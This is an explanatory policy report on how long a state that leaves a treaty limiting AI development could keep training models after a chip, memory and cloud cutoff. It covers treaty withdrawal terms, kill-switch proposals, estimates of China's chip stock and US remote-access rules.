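# Training AI after a supply cutoff: how long a state that leaves an AI treaty could keep going

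## Treaty exit, supply cutoff and what a training sprint uses up

Suppose a member of a treaty limiting AI development gives notice, waits out the notice period and leaves. Nvidia then stops shipping the chips the state's laboratories use to train their models, South Korean memory makers cancel its orders, the Dutch company ASML withdraws the engineers who service its chipmaking machines, and American cloud companies close its accounts. The state still has its data centres, researchers and electricity, and it now wants to train more capable AI than the treaty allowed. How far it gets, and how soon its gains slow, depends on what training uses up and who sells those inputs.

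No state has left a treaty of this kind, because all such treaties are still proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for policing one. Three include export controls on AI chips, two include controls on chipmaking equipment, and one restricts cloud access for states outside the treaty. A "cutoff" means all of these measures together, plus a refusal to sell memory and parts or to service machines. A breakout sprint is the all-out training effort that follows the exit. Breakout time runs from the decision to leave until the state has a capability that the treaty forbade.

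### What a training effort consumes

Training a model takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic. Accelerators are chips built to do it, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend series. A frontier project, which aims to build the most capable model of its day, needs tens to hundreds of thousands of them, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks the industry's hardware and produces many of the public estimates of chip numbers.

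Accelerators differ in speed, so a count of chips can mislead. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts every stock into H100-equivalents (H100e) by multiplying the number of chips by the ratio of their peak rate of 8-bit operations to that of Nvidia's H100. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. The unit takes only peak speed into account. Nvidia's H800 counts as one H100e because it has the same peak speed as the H100, but it does less work because its memory and its links to other chips are slower.

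A processor computes nothing while it waits for data, so modern accelerators need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips placed right beside the processor, to run at speed. Networking matters for a similar reason, because a large run spreads one model over thousands of accelerators that constantly exchange intermediate results through switches, network cards and optical cables.

A training sprint on 100,000 accelerators also needs about 200 megawatts of power, since each accelerator draws about 1,000 watts at full load and a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips once overheads are included. A withdrawing state can usually generate that at home. Spare parts are harder to secure, because power supplies, fans, cables and network cards all fail, and many of the replacements come from abroad. Installed drivers, firmware and programming libraries keep working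 after a cutoff, but the chip's vendor stops supplying fixes and updates.

The final training run, which produces the released model, accounts for a small part of a company's spending on R&D compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put it at 9.6% of OpenAI's in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest went on trial runs at various scales, synthetic data and models that the companies never released.

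That leaves a sprint some spare capacity. If OpenAI had moved all of its 2024 research computation into final runs, those runs could have grown about tenfold. Epoch AI reports that computation for training frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and at that pace tenfold growth takes about 17 months. A state could also switch off commercial services and use their chips for training. In 2025 OpenAI split its computation about evenly between research and serving its users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). But a laboratory can make these moves only once, and taking computation from research means giving up the experiments that show what is worth training.

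A state some way behind the frontier might give up less, because it can copy what has worked elsewhere. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern. MiniMax's higher share fits it, but Z.ai's share does not, and three companies are too few to show whether the pattern holds.

### Who holds each step of the supply chain

Chip production starts with design. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei all design accelerators, often with partners. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) describes how Google sets the architecture of its TPU and leaves the physical design and factory orders to Broadcom, an American chip company. Designers also need specialised software, called electronic design automation, and license ready-made circuit blocks from other firms, as IAPS (the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy) explains. American companies lead the market for that software.

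A fabrication plant, or fab, then prints many copies of the design on a silicon wafer. Each copy, once cut out, is a die. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates nearly all leading accelerators and, by Epoch AI's estimate, does about 90% of the world's fabrication at the most advanced level.

Lithography is the step in fabrication that prints a chip's circuits with light. The newer machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and only ASML makes them. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light (DUV) and can print surprisingly fine features if a fab repeats the printing steps, but this takes longer and spoils more dies. ICLE, an American centre for law and economics, cites the analyst Gregory Allen as saying that the Chinese foundry SMIC was selling 7-nanometre-class chips by July 2022 without any EUV machines. Export controls held SMIC to the low tens of thousands of such wafers a month, when it had planned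 for hundreds of thousands.

SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). By the end of 2025, memory made up about two-thirds of the cost of an accelerator's components, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027.

Advanced packaging joins processor dies and HBM into one working accelerator. In TSMC's version, CoWoS, the dies and memory stacks sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. A chipmaker that has dies but no HBM can only store the dies, in what is called a die bank.

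Contract manufacturers, many of them Taiwanese, build the finished accelerators into servers, which data centre operators then install. Ownership of these servers is less concentrated than fabrication or memory production, but a few American companies still dominate it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

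Output can grow only as fast as the slowest of these steps allows, so a cutoff at one step can have much of the effect of a cutoff at all of them. In 2025, memory and packaging were tighter constraints than advanced fabrication. Epoch AI found that the four largest American designers used over 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS capacity that year but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. A state that had built good fabs but neglected memory would accumulate unused dies and produce few new accelerators.

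Most states are importers, which make no accelerators and buy or rent all they use. A partial producer makes some at home but depends on others for part of the process. China is the clearest example. Huawei designs its own accelerators, but according to You and colleagues, it relied on dies from TSMC and imported HBM until the United States tightened export controls. The United States is also a partial producer. It has received 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022, by Epoch AI's count, but still needs Taiwanese fabs, Korean memory and Dutch lithography.

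### Rented chips, chips in hand and chips that never arrive

A cloud provider can close an account within hours, so rented access can be lost faster than anything else. Renting is common among leading AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and MiniMax rents all the computation it uses for research. The effect of a cutoff depends on where the rented chips are. If they are in the withdrawing state, its government can keep them running, by seizing them if necessary, and they become chips in hand. The state loses access to remote compute, meaning chips in another country that a laboratory uses over the network. Current export controls leave remote compute largely available. As of April 2026, American rules generally permitted Chinese customers to use chips outside China, subject to end-use restrictions and sanctions checks, according to Epoch AI.

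The chips a state already has wear out over years. The share of a stock that fails permanently each year is its attrition, and nobody outside the large operators knows it well. Epoch AI says only that AI hardware generally lasts several years and that the exact figures are disputed. The median time from a leading accelerator's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it is better documented, at 3.9 years, but it mostly reflects the arrival of better chips, not hardware failure. An uncompetitive accelerator can still do all the arithmetic it did when new, and after a cutoff its owner has no reason to retire it.

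Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include kill switches, and three include licences built into a chip's firmware. If the state's chips stopped working when their licences ran out, it would lose them within weeks or months instead of over years. Such licences are some way off. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged that the vast majority of the verification methods they surveyed would need years of research before anyone could use them.

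The cutoff stops new supply immediately but changes nothing in the data centre that day. An importer loses the orders still in its suppliers' factories, where die fabrication begins about 16 weeks before an accelerator ships. A partial producer that loses imported memory can finish the packages it has begun, which typically takes about eight weeks. After that, its output depends on any memory it has stored.

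After that, the state misses out on a large amount of growth in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the accelerators sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In any stock that has kept pace with the industry, most of the computing power comes from the last two years of shipments.

IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* reports an older Epoch AI analysis that attributed about 40% of the growth in training computation to more chips, 27% to better chips and 33% to longer runs. After a cutoff, an importer would be left with only longer runs, because more chips and better chips both require deliveries. If the same shares applied to the fivefold yearly growth since 2020, longer runs alone would give growth of about 1.7-fold a year. That growth could not last long, because a three-month run lengthened at that rate would take more than a year by the third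 year.

### Two senses of a stall

Better algorithms can make up for some of the missing hardware. Effective compute is E = C × A, where C is the amount of computation and A is the gain from better algorithms since some starting date. If a laboratory doubles its computation and finds methods that need half as much for the same result, its effective compute quadruples. Freezing the chip stock stops most of the growth in C, but A can still rise. If the two had contributed equally to progress before the cutoff, progress would drop to half its former pace. It might slow further, because researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments on the same chips.

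In one sense, a state stalls when its AI capabilities improve at less than a specified fraction of their former pace, such as a half or a tenth. The definition needs a fraction because progress may slow for years without ever stopping.

In the other sense, a state stalls when it falls behind other states, whatever its own pace. This can happen quickly. According to Epoch AI, the world's stock of AI computing power, measured in H100e, tripled in 2025. A state that began such a year with a tenth of the world's stock and received no new chips would end it with less than 4%, even if none of its chips failed, and its models might still be improving. Huawei's prospects look similar. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in usable HBM to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese memory production grows. But it expects that Huawei, using only Chinese-made memory, could stay at around 1%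 of Nvidia's output of computing power through 2028, partly because Nvidia is getting more computation out of each gigabyte.

If the treaty survives the exit, the withdrawing state's own progress can slow before it starts to fall behind other states. The remaining members have agreed to limit their own training, so they are advancing slowly or not at all, and the withdrawing state may keep gaining on them even at a fraction of its former pace. It may even reach the forbidden capability before it stalls in either sense, in which case the cutoff took effect too late. If the treaty collapses and the other members resume training at full speed, the withdrawing state starts to fall behind at once, perhaps years before its own progress slows.

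### Why the evidence is indirect

There is no treaty exit to observe, so each kind of evidence covers only one part of the question. Treaty drafts and scenarios show which supplies other states might withhold, but not whether those states would actually give up the sales. Chip counts give the stock that a withdrawing state starts with, but many are based on revenue and analysts' guesses, and Epoch AI's intervals for accelerator sales mostly span a factor of about two. Failure records come from operators who could order replacement parts, and a state that cannot would probably fare worse than they did. Estimates of domestic production depend on how much memory a country can make and how many of its dies work, and producers rarely publish either figure.

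Past cutoffs of companies and countries have known outcomes, but the goods were often different and few of those cut off were racing to build anything. Chinese laboratories under export controls are the closest comparison, though they still get new chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025, not counting compute used remotely. The Chinese record therefore shows what a laboratory can do when chips are scarce, which is an easier position than having no new ones at all. Studies of software progress give the most direct evidence of how A could rise on a fixed stock of chips, but the laboratories behind those gains had more chips to experiment on every year.

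## What treaty drafts and scenarios say happens to a leaver's chips

A treaty's terms can determine how many chips a withdrawing state still has when the cutoff comes. Some drafts would have the state give up almost all of its chips before it leaves. Others would let it keep them all, and a few designs would let other states switch them off remotely.

### Twelve months to disarm

The strictest terms appear in two closely related drafts. One accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book arguing that building artificial superintelligence (ASI) with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. ASI here means AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Article XV of the draft allows a state to withdraw on 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. During those months,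 the state must help the treaty's agency certify that the state will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves. In particular, it must either move all its "covered chip clusters" and advanced chipmaking equipment to an agency-approved holder outside its territory or make them permanently inoperable.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, keep this clause almost word for word. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Their main change is that the agency supervises the handover jointly with the members of an Executive Council, initially the United States and China, and the council approves where the hardware goes. If either country were leaving, it would belong to the council that decides what happens to its own chips.

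A covered cluster is any set of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The MIRI draft bans training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. By the authors' calculation, 16 H100s running 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed would need two years to reach that limit. A leaver that had complied would therefore have almost no chips for a rapid training run, while one that had kept a single data centre with 100,000 H100s could pass the old limit in less than three hours at the same rate. Passing the limit would not by itself give the leaver a dangerous model, because the authors deliberately set it below the level at which they expect danger.

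The authors describe the numbers in the draft as best guesses that need further study. One author, replying to a reader online, expressed little confidence in the specific withdrawal terms because the team had no special expertise in them and expected a lot of negotiation over them.

### Why chipmaking equipment gets tighter rules

Under the MIRI draft, members can normally sell accelerators to one another, with the agency tracking each sale. A sale of chipmaking equipment needs the agreement of the whole Executive Council, which must weigh the risk that the buyer will divert the machines or leave the treaty. Scher and colleagues draw this distinction because accelerators typically stay useful for a few years, whereas a factory can keep making new ones for many years. They worry most about a state that joins, builds up a chip industry as a member, and then withdraws.

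The council could also cap the number of AI chips the world makes each year. The cap would leave room to replace ageing chips and expand modestly, but not to build a stockpile that would shorten breakout time.

These rules would mostly keep importers from becoming partial producers, and would do less about existing factories. China already has chip plants and DUV machines, and only the withdrawal clause would take them away.

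The authors considered a stricter treaty in which members would decommission their existing chips and the supply chain behind them. A state that broke out might then take a decade or more to build what it needed. They chose to leave the chips in place so that people could keep using today's AI, and they accept that this shortens the breakout time. They are optimistic that strong verification, backed by the political will to enforce the treaty, would still stop a rogue state in time.

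### A state that refuses to hand anything over

A state that leaves in order to train more capable AI has a strong reason to keep its chips, but the clause requires it to give them up during the year it is preparing for that training. Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to withdrawal are hard to make work. They cite North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite United Nations sanctions.

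The draft relies first on the threat of force. It allows members to take "protective actions" against any state, inside or outside the treaty, if there is credible evidence that the state is working towards ASI. Except in emergencies, members must try sanctions and similar measures first. They may then sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize chip clusters, or destroy them by military means. The clause has a leaver acknowledge that cooperating in disarming makes such action less likely. The other members would also know where to look for the chips, because the draft requires every state to gather its covered clusters at declared sites and update a register of them at least every 90 days.

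This threat is more believable against some states than others. The military precedents cited are the American and Israeli air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998, and neither country had nuclear weapons. An importer with a few data centres and no nuclear deterrent might well give up its chips under such a threat. The United States and China, which hold far more chips than anyone else, probably would not.

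If a leaver keeps its chips, the coalition can still wait for them to wear out or become obsolete, as MIRI points out in a post on states outside the agreement. But that takes years, and MIRI warns in the same post that a state may rush to build superintelligence if it thinks it can succeed before anyone stops it. Other members that have their own chips may then abandon the treaty and race too if they doubt that they can stop the project.

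### Four months' notice and no handover

Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, makes more pessimistic assumptions in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). Finke imagines that the NATO states and China have agreed to cap the computation used in training, and that none of them can switch off another's chips. Members then comply mainly because they fear for their reputations. Finke recommends a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice, and the recommended terms do not require any surrender of hardware.

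The four-month notice period is based on an estimate of how fast an outsider could catch up. In Finke's example, a state that never signed, and that used to be far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts to build a data centre for them. Members should be able to leave in time to stay ahead of it. Finke assumes that the limit roughly matches what a single American data centre contributes to a current frontier run, and takes two build times from Epoch AI. The fastest schedule for a planned gigawatt-scale data centre is 12 months, while the fastest build of a frontier data centre so far took about four. Finke uses the shorter figure, and adds that building times could fall further if smaller, easier-to-build facilities could reach the treaty's limit.

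Four months' notice would be fairly short by historical standards, at the 28th percentile of a set of 86 international agreements that Finke cites. The Biological Weapons Convention requires three months, the 1991 START treaty on nuclear arms six, and the Paris Agreement on climate change a year.

For a breakout sprint, the missing handover matters much more than the eight-month difference in notice, because Finke's leaver starts with its entire stock of chips. A careful leaver would also buy more before giving notice, since suppliers would have no reason to stop deliveries until then. An accelerator takes about 16 weeks to make, so one ordered on the day of notice would arrive at about the time of exit, if the supplier still honoured the order.

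If an outsider really were about to catch up, a state that left might not face a cutoff, because every other member would have the same reason to leave. They might all resume training and keep trading chips with one another. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. A state that left a treaty without that clause would be breaking it, and the others could cut off its chip supply without waiting for a notice period to end.

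### Chips that other states can switch off

Scher and colleagues mention three stronger designs that would not depend on a leaver's goodwill, though their draft requires none of them. American and Chinese officials could install kill switches in each other's covered clusters. Manufacturers could build every new AI chip with a lock that needs continuing approval from several members. Or members could place important data centres in third countries, whose governments could confiscate or destroy them if the owner withdrew from the treaty.

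A chip with a kill switch runs until someone orders it to stop. A leaver can try to block that order by disconnecting the data centre from outside networks or by removing the device that receives the order. A chip with an expiring licence stops unless it gets a fresh approval that its owner cannot issue, so disconnecting the data centre does not help, and the leaver has to defeat the lock itself. Its engineers would have physical access to the chips and could take as long as they needed, but the chips would be useless for training until the engineers succeeded.

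How much computing a leaver could still do would depend heavily on the length of the licence. If 100,000 H100s received a 30-day licence on the day their owner left, they could perform about 2.6 × 10^26 operations before it expired, at the speed MIRI assumes, or roughly 250 times the limit in its draft. A one-week licence would still allow about 60 times the limit. Other members could prevent this by refusing renewals during the notice period, so that the last licence expired before the exit took effect.

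To judge how far off these controls are, the MIRI authors rely on a 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In it, Aarne, Fist and Withers estimate that developing versions that could stand up to a capable state would take two to five years. Manufacturers would then have to build new chips with the controls, which might take four more years, or owners would have to retrofit old ones. The MIRI authors hope retrofitting would take only one or two years if the treaty's agency were already tracking the chips.

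Even those estimates may be too hopeful for a treaty exit, because they assume a state that tampers with its chips in secret and would suffer badly if caught. A state that has openly left has little more to lose by tampering, so the lock would have to withstand a much more determined attack. Locks would also constrain importers more than partial producers, which have their own chip factories and could make chips without locks as soon as they left. Both would keep any older chips that never had locks.

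### Plan A and the return to pre-deal chips

The scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* has the most ambitious plan for a collapse. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, released the scenario in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, which delays superintelligence until 2040.

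Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains how the two countries would control chips in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). They would jointly tell the few companies that design and fabricate AI chips to supply only licensed customers, and inspectors from both countries would check that the companies complied. They would also trace existing chips through sales records and electricity use, which the AI Futures Project estimates would find 98.5% of them. All chips, old and new, would go into "whitesites", licensed data centres that the other country could audit. A state could hide the remaining 1.5%, and might still have those chips if its rival disabled everything else. The group estimates that a secret project with that little computing power would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

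Plan A allows the total amount of computing power to keep growing, so a state that left late could start its sprint with far more chips than it had when the deal began. Kokotajlo said on the 80,000 Hours podcast, in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), that if the deal broke down, he would want the data centres built since it began to be destroyed, returning both sides roughly to where they started. The podcast's summary gives two ways to do this. Each country could hold kill switches for the other's new data centres, or each could build its new data centres on foreign soil, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. The rival could destroy them there without bloodshed and with less risk of starting a world war.

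A leaver under Plan A would therefore keep its pre-deal chips and lose the rest. If the deal collapsed late, the chips it kept might provide little computing power. Chips installed in 2029 would be six years old by 2035, and the leaver could have maintained their number only if the deal let it replace those that failed.

The switches would have to work almost perfectly. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates that total computing power under the plan would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and 100-fold again by 2040. If one state's stock had grown 100-fold and its rival destroyed 90% of the new chips, the state would still have about 11 times what it had before the deal. If the rival destroyed 99%, it would have about twice as much. Forethought worries that more computing power would speed up an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems rapidly build better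 ones. It uses the AI Futures Project's own estimate that each tenfold increase in computing power makes that process about five times faster. On that estimate, if the deal collapsed in 2033, an explosion that began afterward would run about 25 times faster than one that began without the deal.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by one of the scenario's writers, defends letting computing power grow, but only if the parties take steps in advance to make it easier to control if the deal breaks down. According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the plan's own analysis gives the deal about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

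A rival might also decide not to use its switch. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* describes the arrangement as a stalemate in which each side can destroy the other's computing power if it is willing to lose its own in return. If China left and the United States disabled China's new data centres, China could disable the American ones, which would badly damage an economy that by then relied heavily on AI. An American president might therefore hesitate, and a Chinese government that expected this might leave with its whole stock of chips intact. An importer could not threaten the chip-producing states in this way and could expect them to use their switch much sooner.

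Destroying chips would not undo progress in software either. Under Plan A, companies may look for better algorithms but must publish them, and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. Forethought notes that a state that abandoned the deal could start using the forbidden algorithms almost at once. Even with only its pre-deal chips, it could get more out of each one than it did when the deal began.

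## Counts of the chips each state would keep

If the other members cannot switch off its chips, a withdrawing state keeps all those in its data centres on the day it leaves. Governments rarely publish how many chips that would be, so researchers estimate the number from company accounts, court cases, tenders and satellite images. They have studied China most, but their estimates of its stock in early 2026 still ranged from under two million to nearly five million H100 equivalents.

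### The world total

Most counts start from chip sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates the number of chips sold from the revenue that chip companies report, then divides them among the buyers using disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. A vendor records revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers, so the count includes some chips that won't be in use for weeks or months.

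These records give a world total of about 20 million H100e, not 20 million chips, for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world's total. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives a lower world total because it reported an earlier edition of the same data.

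Both totals are now far too low. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped Google TPUs totaling 2 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the world's stock of chips tripled in 2025 and sales then kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock would pass 50 million H100e by the end of 2026.

### China

The most detailed public count for any country is *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which the newsletter ChinaTalk published in April 2026. Its total of about 2.8 million H100e has four parts.

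| Source of the chips | Median (H100e) | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Sellers' accounts |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | Court cases and press reports, fed into a simulation |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | Company reports and Epoch AI's data on Huawei |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | Tenders and reports on data centres, fed into a simulation |
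| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

Legal imports are the most certain part of the estimate for China because the sellers are public companies. Nearly half of the legally imported computing power comes from the H20, a chip Nvidia slowed down to satisfy export rules. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, equivalent to only 224,000 H100s. Huawei's two Ascend models make up over three-quarters of the Chinese-made total, but they may not reach their advertised speed in use.

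For smuggled and rented chips, the analyst gave each unknown quantity a range of plausible values, drew from those ranges at random many thousands of times, and used the median result as the estimate. The estimate depends heavily on the evidence used to set the ranges. After news broke that Supermicro executives had allegedly plotted to sell billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to China, the median for chips smuggled in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

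A second ChinaTalk analyst worked backwards from what China's AI companies would need to train and serve their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. This agreement adds only limited support, because the analyst said the method involved much more guesswork than counting chips. ChinaTalk says it is confident of the total only to within an order of magnitude, which seems inconsistent with a 90% range that spans less than a factor of three.

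A reader of the article suggested checking the estimate against a Chinese government speech, which put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million H100e inside China. If it is for 8-bit arithmetic, it equals only about 0.8 million H100s.

By ChinaTalk's median estimates, losing cloud access alone would remove 36% of the computing power available to China. If the number of rented chips were at the low end of its range and everything else stayed at its median, the loss would be about a quarter; at the high end, it would be half. The uncertainty may be even greater, because *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the rented total between 670,000 and 9 million H100e, though it describes the lower figure as more likely.

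Newer estimates give a larger total and a smaller rented share. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put China's computing power at 4.6 million H100e in October 2026, about 1 million of it remote, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* used a revised model in November and lowered the remote share to about a fifth. If China left the treaty in late 2026, it would therefore probably keep between 3.5 and 5 million H100e on its own territory.

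### Smuggled chips

A cloud cutoff would not affect the smuggled chips, because they are already in China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two methods and gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled through 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

One estimate starts from alleged cases of chips going missing on the way to their declared buyers. These cases total nearly 300,000 H100e, most of it from two cases involving Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. The researchers scaled the total down for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, then up for undetected smuggling. The amount of undetected smuggling is the largest unknown, since they thought the share detected could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. The resulting estimate was about 530,000 H100e. A second estimate, which multiplies the number of dealers in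 China by the number of chips each one sells, was about 700,000.

Epoch AI's and ChinaTalk's estimates differ more in the type of chips than in the number. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which count for more H100e each than older chips. ChinaTalk also took the Center for a New American Security's estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and counted each chip as one H100e. The Center had assumed that about a third of those chips were older A100s, so its estimate comes to about 103,000 H100e in Epoch AI's comparison.

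Official records capture very little of this trade. C4ADS, an American non-profit that monitors illicit networks, counted 56 chips, worth $1.7 million, that Chinese procurement records named explicitly between July 2025 and January 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Epoch AI found that Chinese customs data recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian data recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China.

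Using Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips in ChinaTalk's April count raises the stock inside China only from 1.8 to 2.0 million H100e. The number smuggled each year could matter more to a breakout sprint. Epoch AI's median for 2025 alone is 480,000 H100e, so a withdrawing state that kept smuggling at that rate after the cutoff would add about a quarter of the stock inside China every year.

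### The United States and everyone else

Customs records show roughly where chips end up. Of the computing power sold since 2022, 72% went to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI. That leaves about 18% for all other countries. A world stock of 50 million H100e split in these shares would put 36 million in the United States, 5 million in China and 9 million everywhere else.

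The evidence for individual importing countries is much weaker. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes Britain, Germany and Japan as playing a marginal role in the largest AI clusters. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) counts installed servers of all kinds, most of them not used for AI: 2.7 million in Britain, 2.5 million in Germany, 2.2 million in Japan, 2.0 million in India and 1.6 million in France, against 33.4 million in the United States and 21.2 million in China. Server counts are a poor guide to accelerator counts, since China has 63% as many servers as the United States but only about 14% as much AI computing power.

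They still allow a rough upper guess. If those five importers and Canada shared the whole 9 million H100e in proportion to their servers, Britain would have about 2 million, Germany 1.8 million, Japan 1.6 million, India 1.5 million and France 1.2 million. These figures are all probably much too high, because the Gulf states, South-East Asia and the rest of the EU hold part of the same 9 million. MUFG's list includes no Gulf state, so even this proxy is unavailable for them.

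Malaysia's chips are easier to count because Chinese companies rent so much computing capacity there. According to ChinaTalk's reading of Epoch AI's data, sites with probable Chinese tenants in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and on the Indonesian island of Batam added about 700,000 H100e between January and October 2026. Three sites in Johor hold roughly 94% of the capacity that Epoch AI tracks at overseas sites linked to Chinese tenants, so Malaysia must host at least 650,000 H100e. That is slightly more than Epoch AI estimates Elon Musk's SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025.

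### Chips on a state's soil that belong to someone else

Malaysia does not own most of those chips, and the same is probably true of many other importers. Epoch AI assigns each chip to the company that controls it, regardless of location, and American cloud companies often build data centres abroad. A count of India's chips by owner would therefore miss an American data centre in India, even though the Indian government could enter it with a few police officers if it left the treaty.

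The government would then have the hardware, but perhaps not a working cluster. The owner's engineers hold the passwords and encryption keys, and the software that assigns jobs and finds faults may run from another country. A company that expected a seizure could lock or erase its machines first, and a treaty's notice period would give it months to prepare. Any estimate of how well the new operators would manage is a guess, though the type of chip would matter a great deal.

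Nvidia servers are the most likely to be usable, because many companies run them and engineers could reinstall standard software. The closest comparison is China's smuggled chips. Nvidia would not service large clusters of them, and ChinaTalk considers it an open question how easily other engineers can repair them. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips would be harder to take over, because they mostly stay within those companies' own platforms and few outsiders have run them. Epoch AI estimates that TPUs made up almost 4 million of the world's 20 million H100e at the end of 2025.

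A state's companies can also own chips abroad, where a host government could seize them. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million Nvidia H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to ChinaTalk. The American authorities returned the applications without action. If they had approved the applications, the two companies would have owned many chips that Beijing could not protect after leaving a treaty.

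### How rented access ends

In November 2026 the United States began to restrict the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, an early example of a government shutting off remote compute. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that until then, US export authorities had advised that selling computing power was not an export, because the customer receives no hardware or software. Under the new rule, a foreign data centre needs a licence to give companies headquartered in China access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s.

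The rule can also cover chips that are already installed, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A supplier needs a licence to rent out chips for training a model that then goes to a Chinese company (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026). Without that provision, a laboratory could have paid a foreign firm to train its model.

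Some operators that already serve Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027, about 90 days after the rule took effect, to obtain permission. Companies can act sooner. In early November, before the rule was published, Oracle called off a deal that would reportedly have let Tencent rent 100,000 chips for five years, according to ChinaTalk. Nvidia had also told its cloud partners to keep at least 51% of their services for customers outside China, though existing leases could continue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*.

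ChinaTalk points to two remaining gaps in the rule. It exempts commercial recommendation systems, which could be a wide exemption if officials interpret it loosely, and intermediaries can hide the real customer. As written, the rule also does not cover data centres inside the United States. A treaty coalition would face the same problems in every member state that rents out chips.

Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* cites a person familiar with the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, who said its major releases, now about six months apart, could be more than a year apart if it lost all overseas computing. This is one anonymous judgement about a company that depends unusually heavily on rented chips. For China as a whole, ChinaTalk calculates that every 10 percentage points of rented computing that the rule stops will delay the growth of China's frontier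 computing by a bit more than a month by the end of 2028. If that relationship stays linear, losing all rented computing would cause a delay of nearly a year. But the calculation assumes that China keeps getting chips from elsewhere, and an importer facing a full cutoff would have no other supply to make up the loss.

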